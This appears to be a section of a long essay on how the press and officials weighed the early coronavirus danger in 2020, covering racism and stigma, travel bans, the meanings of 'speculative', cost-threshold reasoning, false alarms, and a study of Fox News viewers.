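Some critics suggested that racism lay behind Australia's quarantine. The government planned to hold people evacuated from Wuhan for 14 days on Christmas Island, which is 2,600 kilometres off the coast of Western Australia and notorious for its refugee detention centre. According to The Bulwark, Nylah Burton cited the quarantine in Vox as evidence of the racism and xenophobia that the outbreak had unleashed. Overland's *Naming the racism that spreads along with Coronavirus* (2020) described a suspicion among Chinese Australians that the government was treating them as second-class citizens. A speech published as the Australian Greens' *Coronavirus Racism* expressed doubt that the government would have done the same if most of the victims had been white.

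We can't know how Australia would have treated different victims, but we can compare its choice of Christmas Island for quarantine with the alternatives. An article from the University of Technology Sydney (2020) pointed out that the United States had flown its evacuees to California and Japan had flown its citizens straight to Tokyo. Hospitals in Australia's largest cities could have looked after a couple of hundred people safely and more cheaply. The Greens' speech added that the state of New South Wales had offered an air force base. These alternatives are reasonable grounds for suspecting the choice of location, but they don't count against quarantine itself. The United States also quarantined citizens returning from Hubei, the province around Wuhan, and *Yes, there's merit in quarantining people on Christmas Island*, published in The Conversation, defended even the use of the island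 on public health grounds. The government could have had a good motive for isolating people even if it had a bad one for choosing Christmas Island.

A better test of prejudice is whether people's caution followed exposure or appearance. A customer of the Chinatown restaurant told its owner that mainland China had the disease and that "we are not going to come out anymore". At a motel in Indiana, a clerk asked a Hmong man whether he was Chinese, and said he'd been told that anyone from China had to be picked up and quarantined. Such precautions are unjust and also bad at stopping a virus, because they target people who have never been to China and miss a white American who has just flown in from Wuhan. By contrast, someone who stocked up on food or avoided every crowded restaurant was reacting to the virus.

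Prejudice is also a poor guide to how dangerous a disease is, because stigma can accompany a real catastrophe as easily as a false alarm. Malik (2020), in *Pandemics Threaten More Than Our Health*, quoted the sociologist Philip Strong, who wrote in 1990 that "plagues of fear, panic, suspicion and stigma" can quickly follow an outbreak of a new and fatal disease. The Observer ran the column on 2 February under a headline about how we always overplay the threat of the new. But Strong was writing in the wake of AIDS, which was as deadly as people feared.

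### How much harassment there was

Russell Jeung, a professor of Asian American studies at San Francisco State University, made one of the first attempts to count racist incidents during the outbreak. He explained in Columbia Journalism Review's *The media tends to neglect us* that his team searched a database of English-language news from around the world for "covid-19" and "xenophobia". They read 433 stories from four weeks and found 657 separate incidents. People reported attacks over their masks, shops that refused to let them in and taxis that wouldn't stop. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Asian Americans organize in face of racist pandemic reaction* describes what appears to be the same study, covering 9 February to 7 March. Jeung called its results "just the tip of the iceberg" because only the worst cases reach the news.

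He is probably right that the count was too low, but the number of news stories also depends on how hard reporters look for incidents. On 2 February, for example, a Deutsche Welle reporter was asking on Twitter for Asian people's experiences of racism related to the virus. A search for "covid-19" also can't find anything from before the disease had that name. The study therefore shows that there were hundreds of incidents, but not how much harassment had increased. Because it covered the whole world, it also doesn't show how many incidents happened in the United States, where the conservative columnist Stephen L. Miller claimed in The Spectator that only "a handful" of attacks had been authenticated.

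Other evidence suggests the problem went beyond a few videos. In *Attacks on Asian Americans a new contagion*, the political scientists Robert Griffin, John Sides and Michael Tesler reported that recent polls showed more negative views of Asians, with the largest change among Republicans. Polls of attitudes don't measure attacks, but they don't depend on which incidents journalists cover. In Australia, the college for emergency doctors called for unity after reports of increasing racist abuse of emergency staff and patients, according to InSight+'s *Coronavirus no place for racism xenophobia*. One of the doctors it describes, a Gold Coast surgeon, hadn't left the country, but a patient still made a joke of refusing her handshake while her colleagues watched.

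### Stigma and hidden illness

People have often blamed outsiders for epidemics. *The Other Problematic Outbreak*, an article in the Atlantic, describes how stigma fell mainly on European immigrants during the American yellow fever epidemic of 1853, on East Asians during SARS and on Africans during the Ebola outbreak of 2014. To avoid such stigma, the WHO did not name the new disease after a place. In *The Politics of Pandemic Othering*, a review of research on outbreaks from smallpox to Ebola, Kim Yi Dionne and Fulya Felicity Turkmen argue that pandemics make life worse for groups that are already oppressed.

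Health specialists also have a practical reason to worry about stigma. In guidance for political leaders, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020) warned that people in scapegoated groups have historically been reluctant to seek medical care when they have symptoms, which endangers them and everyone around them. If this is right, warning about racism can help control the disease, because patients who stay home for fear of abuse don't get tested and nobody traces their contacts.

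Global Observatory's *Covid-19 Outbreak* (2020) gives an example from the SARS epidemic in Hong Kong. Residents of an apartment complex under lockdown fled before the police arrived, and health officials then had a harder time tracking the disease. This is better evidence for Parmet's worry about quarantine than for the claim that insults make people hide their symptoms, because the residents were running from confinement and might have fled even if nobody had held their illness against them.

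Avoiding stigma can also get in the way of warning people. Ju, Sannusi and Mohamad (2023), in *Stigmatizing Monkeypox and COVID-19*, examined 71 online Washington Post reports, 56 from the first month of the coronavirus outbreak and 15 from the first month of the 2022 outbreak of mpox, then known as monkeypox. They concluded that the newspaper had presented China as the source of the coronavirus and Africa as the source of mpox, and had indirectly portrayed gay men as more likely to catch mpox. Some of their examples are easy to accept, such as the phrase "Chinese coronavirus". But they also object to a sentence of 29 January reporting that five million people had left Wuhan, "some of them surely carrying the disease". Cutting that sentence to avoid stigmatizing people from Wuhan would have deprived readers of one of the most useful things they could have learned about the danger that week.

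Ju and colleagues also found that the Post's early coronavirus reports conveyed panic, while its mpox reports told readers there was no need to worry. This fits badly with the idea that the Post was reassuring its readers in January 2020. But the study covers only one newspaper and ends on 30 January, just before the most notorious headlines.

### The accusation of misplaced priorities

Conservatives were making the accusation within days. James Pinkerton, a former White House aide, predicted "the wokest pandemic" in an opinion piece that the Daily Caller News Foundation (2020) distributed in early February. He listed headlines about racism from MarketWatch, the Los Angeles Times and the BBC, and complained that the Western elite regarded even quarantine as xenophobic. Pinkerton was at least consistent, since he wanted strong measures when many people didn't.

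Most of the others wrote with hindsight. On 24 March, The Federalist's *Hypocritical Media Downplays Wuhan Virus For Weeks, Then Critiques Fox News* (2020) listed six articles as examples of playing down the virus. The Bulwark points out that two of them, a comparison with flu and a column about how brains exaggerate new dangers, didn't mention bigotry. Another was CNN's report, which The Federalist put under the heading "Racist Attacks Are More Threatening Than Coronavirus". CNN had said that the attacks were spreading faster than the virus in the United States, but not that they were more threatening.

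The accusation is fair to Manjoo's column and to Green Left, which both cited the virus's small toll to argue that racism or panic was the more pressing concern. It doesn't explain why the press in general was reassuring. The flu comparisons came from doctors who had other reasons for making them, and concern about racism appeared both in articles that played down the virus and in articles that warned about it. In *The Media Fail Miserably at Coronavirus Coverage* (2020), Alex Berezow and Thom Golab condemned "blatant racism" in the press and also thought the virus unlikely to match flu's annual death toll. It seemed about 20 times deadlier than flu per case, but they didn't expect it to infect hundreds of millions of people. Truthout's *Racist attacks and border militarization intensify as coronavirus spreads*, on the other hand, called social distancing "desperately urgent". As The Bulwark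 replied to the critics, concern about racism is compatible with concern about the virus.

### The dispute over travel restrictions

The accusation is hardest to judge for travel restrictions, because people objected to them as both ineffective and discriminatory. On 2 February the United States began turning away foreigners who had been in China in the previous two weeks and quarantining citizens who had been in Hubei. Miller wrote that "hollers of xenophobia" greeted the order, citing as an example an opinion piece by the epidemiologist Jennifer Nuzzo (2020), *Past epidemics prove fighting coronavirus with travel bans is a mistake*.

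Nuzzo doesn't mention xenophobia or racism, and she doesn't play down the virus. She warned that containment had probably failed, because the virus was spreading too fast and too quietly for anyone to know where all the cases were. She argued that it would soon arrive from countries the ban didn't cover, and that it might already be in the United States. Bans could also discourage countries from reporting outbreaks and interrupt supplies of medicines and protective equipment, many of which came from China. During the Ebola outbreak, American health departments had monitored nearly 30,000 travellers without finding a case, which took staff time away from other work. She wanted the effort to go into tests, vaccines and hospitals instead.

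Vox's *The evidence on travel bans for diseases like coronavirus is clear* (2020) was much more confident, concluding that such bans "don't work" and were "political theater". But its own evidence showed that reducing travel had a small effect. During the 2009 swine flu outbreak, a 40% fall in travel to and from Mexico delayed the virus's arrival in other countries by less than three days on average. The same month as the Vox article, a review of published studies found the effect of travel bans mostly unknown, according to the University of Washington's *Effectiveness of travel bans readily used during infectious disease outbreaks mostly unknown* (2020). In April 2021 Vox added a note saying that its article did not reflect the emerging science.

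Some of that science came from a simulation of the new virus's spread, published in the journal Science on 6 March 2020. UF Health explains that the model divided the world into 3,200 areas around transport hubs and used data on flights, ground travel and known cases. The model estimated that the closure of Wuhan on 23 January did little to slow the disease inside China, where it had already reached other cities, but slowed its international spread by nearly 80% until mid-February. The 80% estimate does not apply to the American ban. The University of Washington's *Travel bans can slow spread of COVID-19* reports that measures to make each infected person less likely to infect others had a larger effect in the model than travel restrictions alone.

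Even a large cut in infected travellers may delay an outbreak only briefly, because the number of infected people abroad keeps growing. Suppose that number doubles every five days, and a travel ban cuts infected arrivals to a fifth of what they would have been. The number infected abroad grows fivefold in about twelve days, so the ban delays the outbreak by only about twelve days before as many infected people are arriving as just before it began.

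Those days help only if a government uses them. Alessandro Vespignani, who led the study, said in a statement from the University of Washington School of Public Health that restrictions alone do little but delay the disease, though "delaying is good because it slows things down". Nicole Errett, who had reviewed earlier bans for Ebola and SARS, likewise reported in National Geographic's *Why travel restrictions are not stopping coronavirus* that most worked only in the short term. Nuzzo was therefore right that a ban wouldn't keep the virus out, but Vox was wrong to treat delay as failure.

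Pinkerton's best example is of a ban that worked in unusual conditions. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine, and nobody there died of the influenza pandemic. At least a fifth of the population died in neighbouring Western Samoa, which took no such precautions. But officials on a small island with few arrivals can watch every ship. By February 2020 the United States already had cases, and far more travellers than officials could track.

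A ban can slow a disease and still be unfair, so none of this answers the objection about discrimination. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Policy Dilemmas in a War on Disease* argues that border controls can slow the virus, but that a government which puts too much emphasis on them encourages people to blame foreigners. The Indiana clerk had done something similar when he treated a rule about recent travel to Hubei as a rule about being Chinese. The American order was based on travel history, but it treated foreigners more harshly than citizens who might have caught the virus in the same place. Countries normally let their own citizens come home, so the difference isn't proof of prejudice, but it did leave a gap in the ban.

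### Whether the warnings made people less careful

The accusation supports the unpreparedness argument only if warnings about racism led people to take fewer precautions. Pinkerton, Miller and The Federalist give no evidence of this. All three quote headlines, and Miller and The Federalist also point to what happened afterwards. Showing an effect would require comparing the behaviour of people who saw articles containing such warnings with that of similar people who didn't. Without that comparison, the claim is unsupported, though it could still be true.

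Warnings about racism might have helped spread the virus by drawing people into crowds, such as the protest against racism in San Francisco's Chinatown on 29 February, shown in a photograph published by Good Morning America. But on the same day Fauci was saying that nobody needed to change their daily habits, so people had little reason to avoid any crowd. Racism itself could also have distracted people from taking precautions. The same Good Morning America report quotes an expert who thought that people were still paying more attention to someone who looked Asian coughing into a shirt than to learning how to stop the spread. Both effects are plausible, but neither has been well tested.

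## When "speculative" is a good reason to set a risk aside

In January 2020 nobody could look up the chance that the new coronavirus would cause a pandemic, so anyone who called the danger speculative was right. The second premise of the unpreparedness argument is that its being speculative didn't justify dismissing the danger, given the evidence and the stakes at the time. Whether that is true depends partly on what "speculative" means. People use the word in at least four senses, and only some of them are reasons not to prepare.

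### What people mean by "speculative"

Some people call a danger speculative because nothing like it has happened before. How reassuring that should be depends on how many chances it has had to happen. Space shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss before *Challenger* exploded in 1986. But if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79% chance of getting through 24 flights safely, so the clean record was very weak evidence against a risk of that size. Anthony Fauci also relied on precedent early in the pandemic. *As Trump criticizes, a look back at Fauci’s early coronavirus statements* (Greenberg, 2020) quotes him saying at a briefing on 28 January that in the whole history of respiratory viruses "asymptomatic transmission has never been the driver of outbreaks". By June he was saying that a large share of infected people had no symptoms and that they could infect others.

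Others call a risk speculative because experts can't agree on its probability. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, recalls such a disagreement over the space shuttle. NASA's managers aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. An outsider who gave the engineers only a one-in-ten chance of being right should still have put the risk at about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the managers' figure. When estimates differ that much, even a small chance that the pessimists are right accounts for most of the risk.

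A more serious complaint is that nobody can explain how the harm would come about. This makes the danger both less believable and harder to prevent. The engineers who designed the shuttle's seals knew that cold could make them fail, so they also knew the remedy was to wait for warmer weather. When nobody knows how a disaster would happen, most precautions are guesses, and it usually makes more sense to spend money on finding out whether the danger is real.

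"Speculative" can also just mean improbable. That may be a good reason to set a risk aside, but only after also considering the size of the harm and the cost of preventing it. Most people who insure their homes don't expect a fire, but they buy insurance because the loss would be so large.

By late January 2020, the coronavirus was speculative mainly because people could not agree on how likely a pandemic was, which is a poor reason to ignore a danger. Pandemics had happened before, and people understood how a contagious virus could cause one.

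### Price's principle and the consequences of error

The philosopher Huw Price sums up a rule of thumb he proposed with Matthew Connelly as "Big bang, low bar": the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. For a technology that might kill everyone, he thinks even the shuttle managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 would be far too high. He suggests comparing it with commercial aviation instead. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is about 1 in 10 million per flight, which he treats as a very crude upper limit.

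Price mainly criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". The editorial contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of actual risks. Price says he isn't taking a side on whether AI is that dangerous. He argues that *Nature*'s editors can't have had the expertise to rule out a danger that some of the field's leading scientists took seriously, let alone with the certainty that such a large danger would require. He calls the dismissal "little short of reckless". He also rejects the idea that both sides should carry the same burden of proof, because wrongly dismissing an extinction risk would do far more harm than wrongly worrying about one.

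Price draws here on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argued in 2007 that people who know they could be mistaken are responsible for considering what would happen if they were. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out to be fine as possible heart attack patients, because missing a real heart attack is much worse. Criminal courts accept the opposite error and let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Douglas considered exempting scientists from this duty but decided against it, since everyone else has it too. If she is right, a doctor needs better evidence to tell a newspaper that a new virus is harmless than to say that it deserves attention.

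The slogan leaves out the downsides of precautions. A very low bar makes sense for reading a report or paying a few people to study a danger, but closing every school in a country needs a much better reason. *Nature*'s position was weak here, because it could have acknowledged the danger with almost no downside. But the editorial also claimed that talk of doomsday drew attention away from real problems. Price's rule doesn't answer that claim, because a risk can deserve some attention and still get too much.

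### Alexander's distinction between predicting and acting

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, thinks most people's mistake in February 2020 was waiting for proof of disaster, rather than predicting badly. The probability they already had in mind was high enough to act on.

Alexander illustrates this with a survey he once ran on a forum about probabilistic reasoning. Many of the forum's frequent users had paid to have their brains frozen after death, in the hope that somebody would revive them. On average they gave this a 12% chance of working, while a comparison group with no interest in the procedure gave it 15%. Those who had paid thought a 12% chance of a very long life was worth the price, whereas the others seem to have treated anything below 50% as a no. Alexander suspects that the people who prepared early for the coronavirus were similar, and gave much the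 same odds as everyone else.

He sees the same habit in the official advice against masks. Doctors have good reason to distrust treatments that nobody has tested in large trials, since many plausible ones have failed. But he thinks health agencies went from "trials haven't proved that masks work" to "masks don't work". He put the chance that they worked at about 80%, which was high enough to justify wearing something so cheap. Scarcity may also help explain the advice. Greenberg quotes Fauci saying in late March that it was really about saving masks for the people who needed them most. If so, officials combined a judgment about the evidence with a decision about who should get the masks, and told the public only the resulting advice.

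Alexander's evidence that the pandemic was hard to predict is weaker than it looks. It includes the superforecasters' 3% forecast of 20 February, which, according to the Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid*, they saw no reason to revise two weeks later. But that was the chance that the WHO would report more than 200,000 cases by 20 March, not the chance of a pandemic. Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020) shows that on 13 March, when the WHO had already declared a pandemic, the superforecasters still put the chance at only 13%. The count stood at about 125,000 and was growing by some 7,000 a day, which would have taken it to roughly 190,000 by the deadline, so a forecaster could expect a terrible pandemic and still predict a total just under 200,000.

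This doesn't damage Alexander's main argument, which depends on what people believed about a pandemic. Hardly anyone wrote that down. He assumes that the experts who reassured the public would have given a disaster about a 10% chance if a reporter had pressed them. Some may have thought the chance was one in a thousand, in which case their mistake was a bad prediction after all.

### How likely a disaster has to be

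Suppose a precaution costs *C*, and would avert a share *r* of a loss *L* if the disaster came. If the disaster has probability *p*, the precaution saves *prL* on average. It is worth paying for when *prL* is greater than *C*, so the probability has to exceed

*C* / (*rL*).

If a precaution costs $10 billion and would prevent a fifth of a $10 trillion loss, it would save $2 trillion in a disaster. It is therefore worth buying if the chance of disaster is above 0.5% ($10 billion divided by $2 trillion). These numbers are illustrative, but a pandemic could plausibly do that much damage, counting lost lives as well as lost income.

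A warning that comes to nothing may also make people less willing to listen next time. Let *K* be the cost of that lost credibility, which arises only if the disaster doesn't come and so has probability 1 − *p*. The precaution is now worthwhile when *prL* is greater than *C* + (1 − *p*)*K*. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives a threshold of

(*C* + *K*) / (*rL* + *K*).

If each false alarm costs $40 billion in credibility, four times as much as the precaution itself, the threshold rises from 0.5% to about 2.5%. The table shows what happens when one of the other numbers changes.

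| Example | Threshold | Threshold if a false alarm also costs $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| The loss is $100 trillion | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| The precaution averts only 2% of the loss | 5% | 21% |
| The precaution costs $1 trillion | 50% | 51% |

Lost credibility matters a lot for precautions that are cheap or do little good. It hardly matters for very expensive ones, which already need a high probability of harm to be worthwhile. Wrongly reassuring people can damage credibility too, but adding another $40 billion for that damage only lowers the original 2.5% threshold to about 2.4%.

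Alexander writes that tough measures such as quarantine and social distancing would have been worthwhile if they had a 10 or 20 percent chance of averting catastrophe. With the illustrative numbers, a 10% chance of disaster justifies spending up to $200 billion on something that averts a fifth of the loss, which would pay for many tests, masks and hospital supplies. A $1 trillion shutdown that averted half the loss would be worthwhile only if the chance of disaster were above 20%. So people in February 2020 could reasonably have disagreed about a shutdown while agreeing that it was time to stock up on supplies.

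### Tiny probabilities of vast harms

In this calculation, a large enough loss can make the threshold as low as anyone likes. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger demands your wallet and threatens to cause immense harm by magic if you refuse. You don't believe the threat, but you can't be certain it's false, and however small a probability you give it, the stranger can name a harm so large that the calculation favours handing over the wallet. By the same reasoning, anyone could veto any project by imagining a large enough disaster. Including the harm from false alarms doesn't help, because the threshold still falls towards zero as the loss grows.

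Price accepts that the objection is reasonable and offers two replies. One is to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, which would rule out the mugger. The other is that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. But if the probabilities are that high, he doesn't need a bar as low as 1 in 10 million, where the objection is strongest. Nobody could show that a new danger has less than a 1-in-10-million chance of happening, so a rule that strict would make it impossible to dismiss one.

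A better reply is that nobody can tell whether a precaution would help when the probabilities are this small. There may be a one-in-a-trillion chance that paying the mugger prevents a catastrophe, but there may be about the same chance that paying causes one. The two possibilities may not cancel exactly, and philosophers still argue about what to do if they don't. But when the only reason to worry about a danger is how bad it would be, "speculative" is a good reason to set it aside.

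The coronavirus was never this kind of risk, because the infected health workers and the closure of Wuhan were evidence of a particular danger. Given that evidence, ordering tests and masks was much more likely to help than to do harm.

### Fauci's defence

Fauci's answer to his critics is that he could only use what he knew. Asked about his early advice on masks, he told Good Morning America that such decisions were "based on the information at the moment" and that scientists have to change their recommendations when the data change. He had also usually warned that the situation could change. On 22 February, when the country had 15 reported cases, he told CNN that the risk was very low but "could change rapidly", and that a pandemic would not spare the United States.

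Il Foglio's *A review of Fauci’s actions is necessary* (2026) sensibly proposes judging such cases by what evidence officials had when they made a decision, which alternatives they seriously considered, and when new data should have changed their minds. A review needs to establish all three to distinguish a reasonable choice that turned out badly from one that ignored what people already knew.

Most of Fauci's forecasts do well on this test. His advice at the end of February that nobody needed to change their daily habits does less well, because it was a decision and not a forecast. Washing hands more often or buying some extra food took little effort or money, so even a modest chance of an outbreak was enough reason to recommend them. Limited information explains why he didn't know what would happen, but it doesn't justify waiting to find out before taking such easy precautions.

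### Three alarms that came to little

The strongest argument for reassurance is that it is usually right. Most new outbreaks don't become disasters, and reacting to them can do harm.

In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one of them died. The strain resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, recounts that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, and that a popular theory held that epidemics came every eleven years, with the next due in 1977. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population, saying that he would "rather be ahead of the curve than behind it".

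The epidemic never came, in the United States or elsewhere. About 40 million people got the vaccine before the CDC suspended the programme over a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases, including six deaths. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people, and more than 4,100 lawsuits followed.

Even so, the programme wasn't a foolish bet. The 1968 pandemic had cost the country about $3.9 billion and the 1957 pandemic about $7 billion. If vaccination had prevented half of such a loss, $135 million was worth spending at any probability above about 7% for a repeat of 1968, or 4% for a repeat of 1957. The programme's final cost was roughly $225 million including legal bills, which raises the thresholds to about 11% and 6%. These sums ignore inflation, which would lower the thresholds, and injuries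 from the vaccine, which would raise them.

The weaker part of the decision was vaccinating everyone before the virus had spread. One member of the CDC's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The CDC's director thought distribution would take too long, with some reason, since in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the big outbreaks began. Researchers in England then gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed even minor symptoms. The sample was small, but this new evidence should have made storage more attractive. Hansen and Tickner conclude that even with hindsight it isn't obvious that mass vaccination was a mistake, though they fault officials for not discussing dissenting views properly.

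When another swine flu arrived in 2009, British newspapers reported predictions of up to 65,000 deaths in the United Kingdom, but fewer than 500 people died. Hilton and Smith (2010), in *Public views of the UK media and government reaction*, held 14 group discussions with 73 people in Scotland that winter. Many accused the media of scaremongering, but participants generally thought the government had done reasonably well and were reassured that it had ordered enough vaccine for everyone. Most of the discussions took place before the press criticized the government for ordering too much, so opinions may have worsened later. The 65,000 figure was the worst case, and neither it nor the actual death toll shows whether the government was right to plan for that many deaths.

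In 2014 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who later criticized the press for playing down the coronavirus, raised a similar alarm about Ebola in *Ebola: The Real Reason Everyone Should Panic*. According to Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex, she cited a CDC projection of a million cases by the end of that year. There were about 30,000, nearly all in Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea. Alexander doesn't count this against her, because she said only that the outbreak might become a catastrophe, and because warnings like hers may have helped to contain it.

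The second of these excuses is risky because people could use it to defend any warning. If the disaster doesn't come, they can say the warning prevented it. Sometimes we can check whether that's true. Swine flu disappeared in 1976 even in countries that had vaccinated nobody, so vaccination can't be the reason. With Ebola, it's much more believable that the response made a difference, because the disease was already killing thousands of people and a large international effort went into stopping it.

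Reassurance can also be right for one audience and wrong for another. A passage in Schneier's *The Risk of Unfounded Ebola Fears* (January 2015) described the fear of Ebola as a far greater threat to Americans than the virus. That was probably true, but the same reassurance would have been terrible advice in Liberia, or for officials deciding how much help to send there.

### How many alarms are false

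People who oppose precautionary rules often claim that regulators constantly overreact. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim for the European Environment Agency in 2013. They used books, articles and interviews to collect 88 cases that someone had described as overreactions to environmental or health risks. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the risk and later evidence had shown, with at least 67% confidence, that the risk didn't exist.

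Only four of the 88 cases passed: the swine flu programme of 1976; a warning label on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people; American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation; and extra planting of corn in 1971 to make up for a crop disease that did much less damage than expected. About a third of the 88 were real risks, including acid rain and destruction of the ozone layer. In another third the evidence was still uncertain, and in 11 cases no government had acted. In seven, the critics had looked at only part of the risk, and in six the real problem was that reducing one risk would increase another.

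This is good evidence that critics exaggerate, since many of their favourite examples were real dangers. It is much weaker evidence that false alarms are rare, because the uncertain cases could include many more of them. The 11 cases without government action include the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which led some British parents to leave their children unvaccinated. Health agencies never endorsed that claim, but it was plainly a false alarm in the ordinary sense.

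Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and some of their choices are debatable. For instance, they list monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although American regulators consider it generally safe to eat. All 88 cases also came from people complaining about overreaction, so we can't tell from them what share of all warnings turn out to be false. To find that out, someone would have to start with a complete list of warnings and follow each one up.

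### Whether people stop listening

False alarms do the most damage when they lead people to ignore a later warning that is true. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the cost calculation to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, a shout costs $60, while a wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks there is more than a 10% chance of a wolf. As many as nine in ten of his shouts might then be false alarms, but the villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three.

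Roulston and Smith then assume that people respond more often to a forecaster who waits for stronger evidence. In their simplest version, a forecaster who warns at a probability of 30% or more gets a response 30% of the time. Even if precautions cost almost nothing, the best threshold is then about 58%, close to the 60% that the UK's Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather. This is a serious argument for not warning about unlikely dangers. But the simplest version also assumes that high and low probabilities come up equally often. When events were rare and the public responded only to near-certainty, setting the threshold above the level given by the ordinary cost calculation reduced expected losses by less than 5%.

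Studies of American tornado warnings disagree about whether people behave like the villagers. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) draws on interviews with people who had recently received a warning. In the years before the interviews, about three-quarters of warnings were false alarms. The odds that someone took protective action fell by about 2% for each additional percentage point of false alarms in their county. Yet people had little idea how common false alarms were, and nearly two-thirds rated them at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency. It is therefore hard to see how false alarms could have changed their behaviour, and the paper advises caution about the result.

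Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found 29% to 40% more casualties where false alarms were common. A University of Washington experiment, described by PreventionWeb, found that false alarms made people less willing to follow weather warnings. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no link between a county's false alarms and protective action in the southeastern United States, and concluded that fears of complacency "may be overblown".

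False alarms about tornadoes seem likely to have some effect on how people respond to later warnings, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and nobody knows whether it carries over to pandemics. Pandemic warnings come years apart, whereas tornado warnings are frequent, and responding to a pandemic may take much more than sheltering for a short time. The best hint that false alarms mattered in 2020 is Lawrence Gostin's admission that, after two decades of them, he underestimated the coronavirus.

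Agencies can do something about lost credibility besides staying silent. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises them to be open with the public, which can reduce scepticism. Roulston and Smith recommend stating the probability. This may not satisfy everyone. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers still call the boy an alarmist when no wolf turns up, though there is a 60% chance that no wolf would appear after any of ten such warnings. But a stated probability lets people with different costs make different decisions. A 5% chance of a pandemic might justify a hospital ordering more masks but not a family cancelling a holiday.

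## Whether reassurance leaves people less prepared

The unpreparedness argument also needs its third and fourth premises, that dismissing the danger reduced preparation and that less preparation meant more harm. Reassurance could affect different kinds of preparation differently. People can take private precautions, such as washing their hands or cancelling a trip, within a day of hearing the news. Officials order tests and masks, often years in advance and usually on the advice of specialists. Voters and legislators decide how much to spend preparing for disasters that may never come. A television host who dismisses a virus might change what viewers do that week without changing how many masks the government has stockpiled.

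Most of the good evidence is about private precautions, and much of it comes from Fox News.

### Two Fox News programmes

In early 2020 the two most popular cable news programmes in the United States were *Tucker Carlson Tonight* and *Hannity*, which aired back to back on Fox. Carlson took the coronavirus seriously from late January. On 25 February he told viewers that even if it killed only half a percent of those who caught it, more than a million Americans would die. Sean Hannity hardly mentioned the virus between late January and the end of February. On 27 February he pointed out that it had killed nobody in the United States, whereas flu had killed 61,000 people there in 2017. A few days later he accused Democrats of using the virus as a political weapon.

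Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Misinformation During a Pandemic*, used this contrast to estimate the effect of playing down the virus. The two Fox programmes had similar audiences and, before the pandemic, similar content. Comparing Fox viewers with CNN viewers would have been misleading, because they differ in age, politics and trust in science. To check how far the programmes differed on the virus, the researchers had five people read the transcript of each episode that mentioned it and judge whether the programme had indicated that the virus was likely to kill many Americans or make them seriously ill. By their ratings, Carlson took the virus the most seriously of the network's evening hosts for almost the whole period, and Hannity took it the least seriously until he caught up in mid-March.

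On 3 April the researchers surveyed 1,045 Republican Fox viewers aged 55 or over and asked when they had first changed their behaviour because of the virus. Hannity's viewers did so about four days later than other Fox viewers, and Carlson's about three days earlier. In February the changes were mostly washing hands more often and keeping a distance from other people. Respondents may have misremembered the dates, though, and people who didn't want to worry may have preferred Hannity in the first place.

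To deal with the second problem, the researchers used an instrumental variable, in this case something that pushes people towards one programme for reasons unconnected with the virus. Hannity came on an hour after Carlson, and in some places more people have the television on at that hour, whatever they are watching. This habit brings Hannity many extra viewers where Fox is popular, but few where it is unpopular. The researchers measured the habit among households that weren't watching Fox and multiplied it by Fox's popularity at other times of the evening. The result predicted how much more a place would watch Hannity than Carlson. They also adjusted separately for the habit and for Fox's popularity, so that a place didn't count as different merely because people there watched television late or liked Fox.

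Places where viewing leaned one standard deviation further towards Hannity (roughly a typical difference between places) had about 34% more confirmed cases on 14 March and 24% more deaths on 28 March. *Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the paper, put the difference in deaths at 26%. That is less startling than it sounds, because if infections double every three days, a place whose epidemic is one day further along will have 26% more of them.

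But without the instrument, the researchers find only 4% more deaths on the same day in the later version. They regard this as a plausible lower bound, because their estimates tended to rise as they adjusted for more differences between counties. They acknowledge that the instrument shifts viewing most in counties with older populations, where the virus did more damage, so the 26% may overstate the effect elsewhere. The result also weakens when they leave out five states with large early outbreaks. The evidence for an effect is fairly good, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

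The comparison was also between Hannity, who dismissed the virus, and Carlson, who warned about it. Part of the gap probably comes from Carlson making his viewers more careful, rather than from reassurance doing harm. Hannity combined silence, a flu comparison and attacks on Democrats, so it's unclear which of these mattered.

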